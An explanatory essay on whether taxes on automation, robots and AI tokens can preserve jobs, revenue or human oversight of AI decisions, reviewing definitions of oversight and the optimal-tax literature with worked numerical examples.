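# Can taxes on automation keep people overseeing AI, and should they?

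## What an automation tax is and what human oversight means

An automation tax is any tax that makes it more expensive to have a machine do work that a person could do. The machine may be a welding robot, a self-service till or an AI system that answers customers' letters. Politicians and economists have argued seriously about such taxes since 2017, mostly as a way to protect workers or to replace the revenue that governments lose when firms pay less in wages. AI systems can also make decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan or pay an insurance claim, which raises the question of human oversight. Human oversight means that a person checks such decisions and has the knowledge, time and authority to overrule them. A tax on the machine would not obviously lead firms to keep that person, even if it kept many other people in work.

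### A worker or a machine

A firm that could use either a worker or a robot compares what each costs after tax. Delaney (2017), in *Bill Gates*, reports the example that made the idea of taxing robots famous. Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, described a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work a year and pays income tax and social security tax on it. Gates thought that if a robot took over the job, governments ought to tax the robot at a similar level.

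In an invented example, a firm pays a worker $50,000 a year plus a payroll tax of 8 percent, about what an American employer pays, so the worker costs $54,000. A machine that does the same work costs $52,000 a year, with no payroll tax. The firm buys the machine to save $2,000, though without the payroll tax it would keep the worker, who would be $2,000 cheaper. If the wage measures what the worker's time is worth elsewhere, the switch uses $2,000 more in real resources to make the same goods. The government also loses the payroll tax and the worker's income tax, unless the worker finds another job that pays as well. In *Should Robots Pay Taxes?*, Abbott and Bogenschneider (2018) base their case on the claim that the tax system leads firms to automate even where automation is not otherwise efficient.

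Gates also complains that a firm can usually write off a robot right away as a business expense, but this argument is weaker than it sounds because firms deduct wages right away too. (A write-off, or deduction, is a cost that a firm subtracts from its profit before it pays tax on that profit.) He made the complaint in an August 2026 essay, which Pringle (2026) reported on in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*. At a corporate tax rate of 21 percent, the deduction brings the worker's cost down to $42,660 and the machine's to $41,080, so the machine is still slightly cheaper.

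An immediate write-off lets a firm take its tax saving sooner. A robot that costs $260,000 and lasts five years saves the firm $54,600 in tax at once, while slower rules would spread the same saving over the five years. This gives the robot the same tax treatment as wages, which firms also deduct right away. The write-off hardly matters for AI that a firm rents by the month or pays for by use, since the fee is an ordinary running expense. The payroll tax does favor automation. The economist Raghuram Rajan focuses on this stronger point in Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*, noting that an American firm pays social security contributions for every worker and none for AI.

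An automation tax changes the other side of the comparison, the cost of the machine. In the example above, a 2 percent tax raises that cost to $53,040, and the firm still buys the machine. A 10 percent tax brings it to $57,200, and the firm keeps the worker. The firm's choice switches at just under 4 percent. If the machine cost $20,000 a year, the government would need a tax of 170 percent to save the job, so a modest tax affects only decisions that were already close.

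### The forms of the tax

Proposals differ in what they charge for:

- A robot tax falls on physical machines or other automation equipment, for example as a percentage of the purchase price.
- A token tax falls on AI usage, counted in tokens, the words, parts of words and punctuation marks that a language model reads and writes.
- A displacement tax charges a firm for each job or task that it moves from people to machines, typically when it lays workers off.
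- A government can also withdraw a tax break for capital, for instance by refusing the deduction for automated equipment, which makes the machine dearer without any new tax.

A token tax is the simplest automation tax to picture, since AI companies already bill customers by the token. In an example from Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a 10 percent tax on a dollar's worth of tokens means the AI company owes the government ten cents.

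Authors do not use these names consistently. Irwin and colleagues call all of these taxes "robot taxes", while Abbott and Bogenschneider use "automation tax" only for a levy modelled on unemployment insurance. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, classes the robot tax and the layoff tax as automation taxes, which employers pay, and the token tax as a tax on AI companies and their products.

In February 2017, the day before Gates's interview appeared, the European Parliament rejected a robot tax that would have funded support for displaced workers. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called Gates's proposal "protectionism against progress". That August newspapers called a South Korean plan the world's first robot tax, though it only reduced an existing tax break for automation equipment. By 2026 the debate had shifted to language models. Irwin and colleagues made the case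 for token taxes at a leading machine-learning conference. Fortune (2026) reported that Gates now wanted to tax tokens as well as robots, and that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly disagreed. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill, introduced by three members of the US House, that would tax large AI companies at a rate that rises with unemployment.

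### What counts as oversight

The example of an insurer that settles claims with AI helps explain the terms used for human oversight. When a customer reports a burst pipe, the system reads the report, the photographs and the policy, then works out whether to pay and how much. The insurer may pay people to review these decisions, and it can give them different roles.

With a human in the loop, a claims examiner must approve each settlement or refusal before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system pays or refuses claims by itself while an examiner supervises, looks into unusual cases, and stops or reverses decisions when needed. With a human out of the loop, the system decides and nobody at the insurer intervenes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a more distant role, over the loop, in which people set the objectives and review overall results. This arrangement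 can handle any volume of claims, but the people in charge learn late about customers the system wrongly refused.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), Baum and Laux say a person is in the loop if the process could not produce a decision without them, and on the loop if it could but they are able to prevent or change the result. They define oversight as an on-the-loop role, held by someone with the preparation and position to monitor the system and step in, so as to reduce its risks substantially. This is stricter than ordinary usage, in which an examiner who must approve every refusal and reads the file with care surely oversees the AI. But the stricter definition is useful because requiring someone's approval doesn't ensure that they check the decision, and people will generally sign a form that needs a signature. Baum and Laux allow that an attentive supervisor on the loop may do more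 good than a perfunctory approver in it.

The phrase "human in the loop" also has several meanings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces them to aviation, where the human has to prevent harm; autonomous weapons, where the human has to authorise an action; and machine learning, where people's feedback and labels are used to train the model. An insurer could have humans in the loop in the machine-learning sense, labelling photographs of damaged kitchens to train its model, and still have no one who can overturn a refused claim.

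It also matters how much the person can change the outcome. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use the example of a car's route planner. The driver may accept or reject a single route, choose from several, or take part from the start by deciding when to travel and where to stop. At the insurer, the same range runs from a clerk who can only release or hold a payment to an examiner who can ask for new evidence and change the amount. Chiodo and colleagues think close human involvement offers the best prospect of safety. But *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) argues that a person needs a view at least partly independent of a system to judge it, and that close joint work can weaken that independence. An examiner who has built up the file with the AI, working from its summary, is badly placed to notice what the summary omits. Neither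 argument is based on measurements, and the better arrangement probably depends on the kind of error the insurer most needs to catch.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets four conditions for an effective overseer. They must be able to change the outcome, know that a risk is imminent and what would avert it, control their own actions, and want to avert the harm. Each condition can fail separately. An examiner with a few seconds for each file does not know enough, one whose manager reinstates every refusal they overturn has no power, and one whose bonus depends on closing files quickly may not much want to find a mistake. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines oversight as effective if it makes harm rarer and less severe, and adds that organisations have to assign the role to particular people and train them for it.

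When a person formally signs off decisions but catches few or no errors, the firm has only nominal review. DLA Piper, a law firm, says this can happen when a company's governance document puts a person in the loop but its actual workflow gives that person little time. European data protection law does not accept this as human involvement. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), repeats official guidance that a decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies the machine's results without any real influence on them. Verification is a broader term for any checking of AI output by people or other software. An insurer could run every claim past a second AI model, and perhaps catch many errors, without any human oversight.

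### Jobs, revenue and the power to overrule

Supporters of these taxes mostly want to preserve jobs or raise revenue. Keeping people able to check and overrule AI is a different goal, and it rarely comes up.

Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat and a sponsor of the House bill, makes the jobs goal explicit in *Tax AI to Create Jobs*. He answers the objection that a tax would slow the adoption of AI by calling this "a feature as much as a bug". The reason for the revenue goal is that, by Ramzanali's figure, about three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labor, so a shift of income from wages to capital would reduce what the government collects.

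The fear that automation must empty the treasury may be overdone. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, cite projections by Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner in which AI improves the federal budget in every scenario, and improves it most when workers lose their jobs to AI and the gains go to those at the top. In these projections, growth adds more revenue than lost wages take away, though debt still rises. These are scenarios, not forecasts. Gordon and Patel would rather tax capital income more effectively than single out AI. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, also rejects special taxes on AI and prefers a shift toward taxing consumption.

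The two familiar goals also conflict. As Gordon and Patel point out, a tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, and a tax that raises substantial revenue can do little to slow AI down. The token tax of Irwin and colleagues, for example, would apply only to final consumption and exempt AI services that one business sells to another. An insurer that replaced its claims handlers with AI would therefore pay no tax on the tokens, so the tax would not affect its choice between workers and AI. It might raise a good deal of money, but it would do nothing directly for the handlers.

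Nearly all of these proposals leave out human oversight. Casar wants the proceeds to pay for a jobs program in elder care, infrastructure and schools, and lists safety protocols against out-of-control AI as a separate policy. Gates pairs the tax with "Human Reserved" work, occupations that society would keep for people, according to Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026). People in those jobs would have no AI decisions to overrule, because they would do all the work themselves. Irwin and colleagues come closest, since they worry that citizens will lose influence over governments that no longer depend on their labor. But that is a concern about political power, and a token tax is an odd response to it because the tax would itself give governments income that does not come from workers.

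The insurer could keep its entire staff and still lose human oversight. Suppose it moves the examiners to sales and the telephones and lets the AI system settle every claim. Nobody would check the system's decisions, even though every employee still had a job. The examiners wouldn't be checking them either if they stayed at their desks and clicked "approve" all day. Suppose instead that the insurer lays off most of the department and keeps a small team of experienced examiners. They see every large refusal and a random sample of the rest, have time to read the files, and can reverse the system's decisions without asking permission. If the team is big enough for the number of claims, oversight would be good despite the layoffs. A government that counted jobs would prefer the insurer that kept everyone, even though a customer with a wrongly refused claim would be better off with the one that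 kept the small team.

Jobs and oversight have one connection, which is that reviewers have to learn the work somewhere. An insurance industry that has stopped employing claims handlers will eventually struggle to find anyone who can judge a fair settlement for a burst pipe. A tax that preserves jobs might therefore help oversight years later, but only if the jobs it preserves teach people to spot bad decisions.

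## Taxing machines to reduce inequality: what optimal tax theory finds

Saving a job by taxing a machine can waste resources. If a machine does for $45,000 a year what a worker does for $50,000, and the worker could earn $50,000 elsewhere, a tax that keeps the worker in place costs society $5,000 a year. Economists use optimal tax theory, which weighs what taxes achieve against what they waste, to judge when that loss is worthwhile. For machines, the starting point is a 1971 theorem showing that, under its assumptions, the loss is never worthwhile. Since 2017 economists have been looking for exceptions, and several have found a case for taxing robots to reduce inequality, but only at a few percent and perhaps only temporarily.

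### Why the textbook answer is zero

An economy has production efficiency when it cannot make more of one good without making less of another. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved in 1971 that a government should preserve production efficiency even if it has to raise money through taxes that distort other choices, such as how many hours people work. It may therefore tax what households buy and earn, but it should not tax what firms buy for production, including robots.

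The argument starts from an economy with a robot tax, which makes firms use too few robots. The government abolishes the tax. Output rises, and the pay of claims clerks, for example, falls while the pay of software engineers rises. The government then cuts the tax on clerks' wages and raises the tax on engineers' wages until both groups take home what they did before, and it adjusts taxes on goods to keep shop prices the same. Households can buy what they bought before for the same amount of work, but the economy now produces more, and the government can give the surplus away. Since the same steps apply to any robot tax, the best robot tax is zero.

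The proof assumes competitive markets in which prices reflect all costs, so market failures can supply a separate case for a tax. It also assumes, as Costinot and Werning (2022) describe the theorem in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, that the government can tax every good and every kind of labor at its own rate. Robot tax models drop this second assumption. Real income taxes do not distinguish between $50,000 earned settling claims and $50,000 earned writing software, and if they did, many engineers would change their job titles to lower their tax.

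In the model of *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), AI replaces some workers and makes others more productive. If a government could tax the workers whom AI helps, it could keep the replaced workers at their old wage without taxing AI, and the taxed workers would still be better off than before AI improved. The tax rate needed to do this rises with AI's productivity up to a point and then falls.

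The fact that everyone faces the same income tax schedule does not by itself justify a robot tax. Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that machines should still go untaxed if workers differ only in speed, so that one fast worker does the work of two slow ones. Relative wages are then fixed, so a robot tax cannot narrow the wage gap. Hisahiro Naito found in 1999 that this result can fail when workers have different kinds of skills, because a tax on production can then raise one group's wage relative to another's.

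### A tax that lasts one generation

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) apply this idea to the United States in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*. They conclude that the government should tax robots only until today's routine workers, who can no longer move to other occupations, retire. The original abstract of the discussion paper of the same title (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro 2017) instead tied the tax to partial automation in a system that paid everyone an equal rebate. The December 2020 revision of that paper contains the argument about generations and the full model behind it.

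The model has two kinds of workers. Routine workers do tasks that robots could also do, and non-routine workers do work that robots make more valuable. "Robot" here covers any technology that does both, including software. As long as firms use both robots and routine workers for routine tasks, the two must cost the same, so the routine wage equals the cost of a robot plus the tax on it. A 5 percent robot tax therefore raises the routine wage by 5 percent. It also lowers the non-routine wage, because firms buy fewer of the robots that make non-routine workers more productive. In the simple version of the model, the non-routine wage falls by about 5 percent if non-routine labor earns 48 percent of output, the share that the three economists fit to US data.

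Narrowing the wage gap helps because the government knows a person's income but not their hours or type of work. Suppose a clerk earns $20 an hour for 40 hours a week and an engineer earns $40 an hour. If the government is generous to people who earn $800 a week, the engineer can get the same help by working only 20 hours. To prevent this, the government has to give clerks less than it would like. A 5 percent robot tax changes the wages to $21 and about $38. The clerk now earns $840, and the engineer has to work about 22 hours to match it. Because the engineer now gains a little less free time by cutting back to the clerk's income, the government can give clerks a little more.

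The tax also reduces output. The loss is tiny at first but grows quickly as the tax rises. In the simple version of the model, if nobody changes their hours, a 5 percent tax cuts the part of net output that comes from non-routine workers by about 0.25 percent, and a 10 percent tax cuts it by about 0.9 percent. Even a tax of a fraction of a percent brings some benefit by narrowing the wage gap, so the best tax is small but above zero.

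In the full model, people choose their occupation once, before working for four decades and retiring for two. The robot tax fades because of this one-time choice. Generosity toward routine workers makes routine work more appealing to young people just as robots are making it less valuable, but it can't change the occupations of older workers, who have already chosen. The best plan therefore treats older routine workers generously and offers the young much less redistribution, so that more of them train for non-routine work. Once the older workers have left the workforce, there is little special help for low earners. Engineers then have no reason to cut their earnings to a clerk's level to get it, and the robot tax would only waste output.

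Rebelo and colleagues calculate the following tax rates, as a percentage of the robot's price. Besides the main plan, they try one in which robot prices fall as fast as computer prices did between 1995 and 2015, and one that starts in 1988, when the automation they study began.

| Decade of the plan | Main plan, from 2018 | Robot prices fall like computer prices | Plan starting in 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
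| First | 5.1% | 5.7% | 9.1% |
| Second | 2.2% | 0.2% | 2.9% |
| Third | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

The main plan has no robot tax after the third decade. These rates are less of a change than they seem, because the ordinary tax on income from equipment and software already works like a robot tax. The three economists estimate that it was equivalent to a robot tax of 3.8 percent of the purchase price before the 2017 US tax reform and 1.8 percent after it. Their plan would add a little over three percentage points in its first decade, but by the third decade it would tax robots less than the existing system does.

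Compared with the best possible income tax alone, the robot tax is worth as much as a 0.21 percent rise in everyone's consumption. But older routine workers gain up to 2.2 percent, and older non-routine workers lose about as much. The tax mostly moves money between people who are already working.

The plan also depends on the government keeping its word. In 2038 there will again be older routine workers who cannot retrain, and a government that made a new plan then would want to tax robots to help them. Young people who expected this would have less reason to train. Another weak point, at least for AI, is the assumption that young people can move into occupations that are safe from automation. Under the plan, 88 percent of new workers in the first decade choose non-routine occupations, against 71 percent under the current tax system. That works if machines keep making those occupations more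 valuable. When the three economists fix the number of people in each occupation in advance, the robot tax is higher and reaches zero only in the very long run.

None of this supports Gates's reason for taxing robots, which was to replace the tax that routine workers used to pay. In the model, automation increases total tax revenue, so there is no lost revenue to replace. The model may be too optimistic about public finances, though. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, point out that government spending in the model is a fixed fraction of consumption, with no public services whose costs could rise along with wages. They add schools and hospitals to a model of the European Union and assume that these services grow as people demand more of them. Automation then makes the economy 12 percent larger and raises tax revenue, but the deficit still grows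 by nearly one percent of value added. This is a reason to find more money, but not a reason to tax robots in particular.

### Setting the rate from observed wages

Guerreiro and colleagues have to specify who does which task and how easily robots replace workers. Costinot and Werning instead try to derive the tax from how much robots change wages at each level of the pay scale, which economists can measure. They reason that if a tax is already at its best level, a tiny increase should do exactly as much good as harm.

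The harm comes from the robots that firms stop buying. With a 3 percent tax, the last robot a firm gives up would have added $103 of output for every $100 it cost to make, so society loses $3. The good comes from narrower wage gaps. The government can now adjust the income tax so that people at each rung of the income ladder stay as well off as they were, and have some money left over, since it has less inequality to correct. In words, the condition for the best tax comes to this:

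tax rate = money left over from narrower wage gaps ÷ value of the robots that firms give up

If a small increase in the tax leads firms to give up $100 million of robots and leaves the government with $3 million, the right rate is 3 percent. A tariff might narrow wage gaps just as much while reducing imports by $3 billion, in which case the right tariff would be 0.1 percent. These rates do not depend on how strongly one dislikes inequality, because people at each point in the wage distribution remain as well off as before. They also do not depend on exactly how robots and workers divide tasks, as long as the wage effects are right.

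The published rates are 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value and 0.03 to 0.11 percent for imports, according to *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022), an article from MIT, where both economists work. Their April 2022 draft gave 3.78 to 6.42 percent for robots. The range changed so much between versions that it is a rough guide at best, but both versions are far too low to have saved the factory worker's job in Gates's example if the robot were much cheaper than the worker.

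The optimal tax depends heavily on how a technology affects wages. For robots, the evidence comes from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that in the United States from 1990 to 2007, one more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by about 0.4 percent. Those were industrial robots, which mostly displaced factory workers. Language models do different work for different people, so their effect on wages can't be inferred from that of industrial robots. If AI cut the pay of lawyers and programmers more than that of cleaners, the same formula would give a subsidy instead of a tax.

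The best tax on machines may also shrink as robots spread. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), the published article, gives an example in which it falls as automation and inequality rise. The tax works by discouraging additional robots, and when robots are already widespread, one more hardly changes anyone's wage. The gains from such taxes are small in any case. In the draft's numerical example, they are minimal even when income taxes are badly set and the best tax on machines is large. In Dizikes's article, Werning says supporters of a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

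Thuemmel (2023), in *Optimal Taxation of Robots*, gets a still lower figure, at most 1 percent. His model splits non-routine work into cognitive and manual jobs, and lets people in the same occupation earn different wages. Routine workers, such as clerks, often earn more than manual workers, such as cleaners. A robot tax therefore narrows the wage gap between engineers and clerks but widens the one between clerks and cleaners. These effects partly cancel out, so even a small reduction in automation is enough to offset the remaining benefit.

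### Why the newer models disagree

Three recent papers on AI reach conclusions that look incompatible. One concludes that robots should not be taxed, another that AI should be subsidized and later taxed, and the third that AI should be taxed only after human labor has lost most of its value. Their differences come more from their assumptions about workers and machines than from their economic reasoning.

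Nakatani and Miyamoto (2026), in *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, make automation equipment 50 percent more productive in a model of the US economy and look for the best long-run rate for each of four taxes, changing one at a time. The best robot tax is zero. Much of the reason is that a robot tax reduces investment in the equipment that has become more productive, and over the long run this loss in efficiency outweighs what unskilled workers gain. The government in this model can also send money directly to unskilled workers, which the government in Guerreiro and colleagues' model cannot do, so it has less need to raise their wages by making robots more expensive.

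The finding that the best robot tax is zero depends on how easily machines replace people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms shift their mix of machines and workers when the relative price of the two changes by 1 percent. Nakatani and Miyamoto use 1.9, from an earlier estimate. When they raise it to 20, so that machines and unskilled workers are nearly interchangeable, the best robot tax rises toward 10 percent. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, fitted to US wages since the late 1980s, robots and routine workers are perfect substitutes. That probably explains much of the gap between their 5.1 percent tax and Nakatani and Miyamoto's zero. Faster progress matters less. Even if automation equipment becomes three times as productive, the best tax in Nakatani and Miyamoto's model is only 1 percent.

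Of the four taxes, Nakatani and Miyamoto get by far the largest gain from a consumption tax that pays for transfers to unskilled workers. The rate is 66.8 percent of the pre-tax price, and output falls by 20.5 percent, so they warn against reading the result as a recommendation. In an earlier version, they advised cutting the consumption tax instead. Both versions find an optimal robot tax of zero, which is a reason to trust that result somewhat more than the rest.

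In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) divide workers into manual and cognitive rather than routine and non-routine. They assume that ordinary machines raise the pay of cognitive workers relative to manual workers, and that AI does the reverse. As in the earlier models, the government cannot see which type a worker is. At first it is cognitive workers who might cut their hours to pass for manual workers and collect help meant for them. AI makes this less tempting by narrowing the pay gap, so the best policy subsidises AI and taxes ordinary machines.

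The optimal taxes and subsidies reverse when AI has pushed cognitive wages down far enough. Growiec and colleagues describe the turning point as the moment when cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs. In their model, however, nobody can change type, and the reversal happens when manual workers become the ones tempted to pass for the other group. The government then wants to help cognitive workers, and more AI would widen the gap it is trying to close, so it should tax AI and subsidise ordinary machines and manual labor. An equal basic income for everyone does not change these results.

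The paper gives only the direction of each policy, with no rates or estimate of the cost. Each policy has a cost, because a subsidy leads firms to install AI that is not worth its price, and a tax keeps them from installing AI that is. The sequence also assumes that AI hurts cognitive pay more than manual pay. That is plausible for language models, but the long-run effect is still uncertain and could change if cheap robots follow.

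In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood mainly examine where tax revenue will come from as wages shrink relative to the economy. They derive a ceiling on labor tax revenue. If working hours respond to take-home pay with an elasticity of 0.5, a common estimate, the ceiling is about 49 percent of output when capital earns 35 percent of income, 18 percent when it earns 80 percent, and 5 percent when it earns 95 percent.

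For this period, Korinek and Lockwood recommend shifting toward taxes on consumption, which reach income from any source once people spend it. Like Irwin and colleagues, they would tax tokens only in final consumption, and they would treat robot services the same way. They apply the Diamond and Mirrlees theorem to robots and computing hardware and advise against taxing them, except as a fallback if evasion or other practical problems limit the consumption tax. The theorem fits their model well because all workers in it supply the same kind of labor, differing only in how much they supply per hour, so a robot tax cannot narrow wage gaps. They acknowledge that with different kinds of workers, a robot tax could encourage inventions that assist people instead of replacing them, though they expect this to stop working once labor has lost most of its value.

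Korinek and Lockwood want to tax the machines themselves only in a later period. They imagine AI systems that own the capital and spend much of what they produce on purposes of their own, which consumption taxes don't reach. People then live entirely on tax revenue. Taking more now leaves less capital to grow, so the best tax rate depends on how impatient people are. Korinek and Lockwood put it at about 4 percent a year, or 11 percent under different assumptions about growth and saving. A 4 percent tax slows growth enough that after ten years the capital stock is about a third smaller than it would have been with no tax.

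Other economists would change the income tax instead of taxing machines. Bastani and colleagues cite work by Henrik Kleven and Owen Zidar (2026) in which automation justifies a more progressive tax on labor. This fits the results on robot taxes reasonably well, since in most of these models the income tax or direct payments do most of the redistribution and a robot tax adds a little.

### Where a reviewer would fit

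None of these models includes human oversight. Machines in them do a task at some cost and never make mistakes such as refusing a valid insurance claim, and nobody's job is to catch errors. An insurer that keeps a small team of examiners to check its software would have higher costs than one that keeps nobody, with no benefit. The tax rates from this literature therefore reflect how much output a government should give up for more equal wages, and they would be the same whether or not anyone oversaw the machines.

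In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, the workers most like AI reviewers are non-routine workers, who become more valuable as firms use more robots. The same may well be true of reviewers as firms use more AI, since an insurer with no AI needs nobody to check it. But a robot tax narrows the wage gap partly by lowering non-routine workers' pay. If reviewers belong in that group, a tax designed to help the clerks AI replaces would also reduce what firms are willing to pay the people who could overrule it.

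## When firms automate too much

The theorem that machines should go untaxed assumes that prices reflect all costs. Suppose instead that a firm saves $100 by automating a job and other people lose $500 as a result. A tax that stops the firm makes the country richer, whatever its effect on equality. Economists call the $500 loss an externality, a cost that falls on others and that the decision-maker does not count. A tax equal to that cost is a Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou. Economists have looked for such costs in the tax code, in the finances of people who lose their jobs, and in the sales of competing firms. The taxes they calculate range from about 5 percent to one that would double the price of AI, and the largest depends on the most fragile assumptions.

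### A tax code that favors machines

*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) is the best-known attempt to measure whether American taxes push firms toward machines. It puts the tax on labor, meaning the gap between what a firm pays for a worker and what the worker gets out of it, at 25.5 percent. That gap consists of a payroll tax of 15.3 percent, an income tax that averages about 10 percent for all but the top earners, and some waste on benefits, which workers value at about 65 cents on the dollar. The tax on machines is the gap between what an investment earns and what the investors keep after corporate tax, personal tax and write-offs. For equipment and software, it fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform. More generous write-offs explain about half of the fall up to the 2010s. *How the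 US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (MIT Stone Center, 2026) still gives 25.5 and 5 percent as the current rates.

Taxing labor and machines at different rates can be justified. A government should tax more lightly whatever shrinks more when taxed, so a low rate on machines would make sense if they were much more sensitive to tax than workers. Acemoglu and colleagues read the evidence as showing that the two respond about equally. They then argue for a lower rate on labor, because people who lose a job typically suffer a lasting fall in earnings of around 15 percent. A job is therefore worth more to the person who holds it than the next best option, and the economy has too few jobs. Their best rates are 18.2 percent on labor and 26.7 percent on capital. With those rates, firms would make the right decisions about automation without an automation tax, as Diamond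 and Mirrlees would predict.

The case for taxing automation starts when a government cannot or will not fix its other taxes. Suppose a clerk costs a firm $50,000 a year and a machine can do the same work for $49,900. The firm saves $100 by switching. On the paper's figures, the job was worth $37,250 to the clerk after tax, and she would have done it for about $31,700. If she finds no other work, the economy now uses nearly $50,000 of equipment to replace work she would have done for less than $32,000. Most people in her position do find other work, so the usual loss is smaller, but even a small loss can outweigh the firm's $100 saving.

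Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation, which displaces a worker and barely raises productivity. Some of it always happens, because firms keep automating tasks until the next machine is hardly cheaper than the person. A small automation tax stops only these last, nearly worthless steps. A larger one also blocks machines that would have saved real money, which limits how high the rate should go. Acemoglu and colleagues put that limit at 10.15 percent if no other tax changes, so firms would automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than that. They also work out what happens when the government can adjust one other tax too.

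| Policy | Tax on labor | Tax on capital | Automation tax | Change in employment | Gain in welfare, as extra consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US taxes in the 2010s | 25.5% | 10.0% | none | | |
| Best taxes on labor and capital | 18.2% | 26.7% | none | +4.02% | 0.38% |
| Automation tax alone | 25.5% | 10.0% | 10.15% | +1.14% | 0.09% |
| Automation tax and a new capital tax | 25.5% | 8.4% | 12.9% | +1.59% | 0.14% |
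| Automation tax and a lower labor tax | 24.9% | 10.0% | 13.1% | +1.96% | 0.18% |

The automation tax alone raises the share of national income that goes to workers from 56 to 57.9 percent and lowers output by only 0.1 percent. But the welfare gain is less than 0.1 percent of consumption, about a quarter of what the best ordinary taxes would achieve.

The fourth policy taxes automation but cuts the tax on capital, because only machines that take over new tasks displace workers. A second robot in a paint shop that robots already run displaces nobody, and cheaper painting means more work for the people who assemble the cars. The automation tax would therefore have to apply only when a machine takes over a new task, which is much harder to administer than a tax on every robot.

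If the aim is simply more jobs, cutting payroll tax looks better. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that capital tax cuts between 2000 and the mid-2010s cost about $163,000 in lost revenue for each job they created. A labor tax cut with the same total cost would have created a job for every $46,000, and a capital tax cut combined with an automation tax would have created one for about every $67,000.

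#### Is the bias real?

The Tax Foundation, a Washington research group, disputes both the measurement and the remedy. In *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, Watson points out that an immediate write-off removes the tax on an investment that only just breaks even, which is how economists usually think investment should be treated. He adds that firms also deduct wages immediately, and cites estimates by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman that put the tax on labor only slightly above the tax on capital in 2018.

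That equal treatment applies only to the firm's own profit tax, not to the payroll and income taxes on the worker. It also does not hold when firms borrow, because a firm that buys a machine with a loan deducts both the machine's price and the interest. Under the formulas in Acemoglu and colleagues' paper, the total tax on such a machine can be negative. Saez and Zucman's figure covers capital in general, whereas the 5 and 10 percent rates are for equipment and software, the kinds of capital that replace people.

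Watson still disagrees with Acemoglu and colleagues about the ideal taxes. If the tax on a break-even machine is zero and the tax on a worker is 25 percent, the gap is wider than Acemoglu and colleagues say, but Watson accepts it because he thinks investment eventually raises wages. Whether he is right depends on how much people cut their saving when the government taxes the return. Many theoretical models assume that in the long run they cut it without limit, which makes the best tax on capital zero. Acemoglu and colleagues rely on recent studies of wealth taxes in small European economies, which find a much weaker response. Their conclusion that labor is overtaxed still holds if the response is 50 percent stronger than they assume, but not if it is unlimited. When they assume that capital markets work as badly as labor markets, the gains from reform fall by about half.

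Watson cites a study of 17 countries in which robots raised productivity and wages without reducing total hours. This does less than it seems to undermine the claim that firms automate too much, because it describes the average robot. A firm's last and least useful robot could still replace workers while adding little to productivity.

AI raises a harder problem, which Acemoglu and colleagues mention in a footnote. Their argument assumes that firms choose freely among machines that already exist, so that the last one adopted is barely worth having. If firms are waiting for a technology that cannot yet do the job, the first version that can may be far cheaper than the person. Suppose a language model becomes able to draft an insurer's letters for $3,000 a year where a clerk cost $50,000. The model would not be a so-so technology, and this argument for taxing it would no longer apply. A good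 deal of AI adoption since 2023 probably resembles this example more than the $49,900 machine that barely undercuts the clerk.

### Displaced workers who cannot borrow

Firms could automate too much even under a perfect tax code. People who lose their jobs to machines usually earn much less for a while, then recover part of the loss as they retrain or move to other work. They would like to borrow against the better years ahead, but banks rarely lend to the unemployed on those terms. Beraja and Zorzi (2024) show in *Inefficient Automation* that this difficulty borrowing is enough to make firms automate too fast.

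A decision that lowers someone's wage isn't normally inefficient, because the employer gains what the worker loses. The government can dislike the result without the economy being any poorer. But the decision can be inefficient when the worker loses pay now and the firm gains later. Suppose automation costs a clerk $5,000 in pay this year and brings the firm future profits worth slightly more than $5,000 today. The firm calculates that value using the market interest rate, which reflects the patience of people who have savings. The clerk has none and is behind on the rent. She would gladly give up $7,000 of her later income to have the $5,000 now, but nobody will offer her that trade. The firm has no reason to consider this, because her need for money now doesn't affect its profits.

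Slowing automation gives the clerk more money in the years when she needs it most, in exchange for a lower income later. Beraja and Zorzi prove that a government can leave some people better off and nobody worse off by combining two policies. It taxes automation, which keeps up the pay of workers like the clerk in the early years. Workers in other occupations lose a little from the tax, because automation would have made their work more valuable. To compensate them, the government also slows the movement of displaced workers into those occupations, which keeps wages there up.

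Slow moves between occupations and limits on borrowing make firms automate too much only when they occur together. If displaced workers could change occupation at once, as in Costinot and Werning's model, their income would drop once and stay there, so they would have no higher future income to borrow against. If they could borrow freely, as in the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, they would get through the years of low income without help. In either case a robot tax could reduce inequality, but it would lower output.

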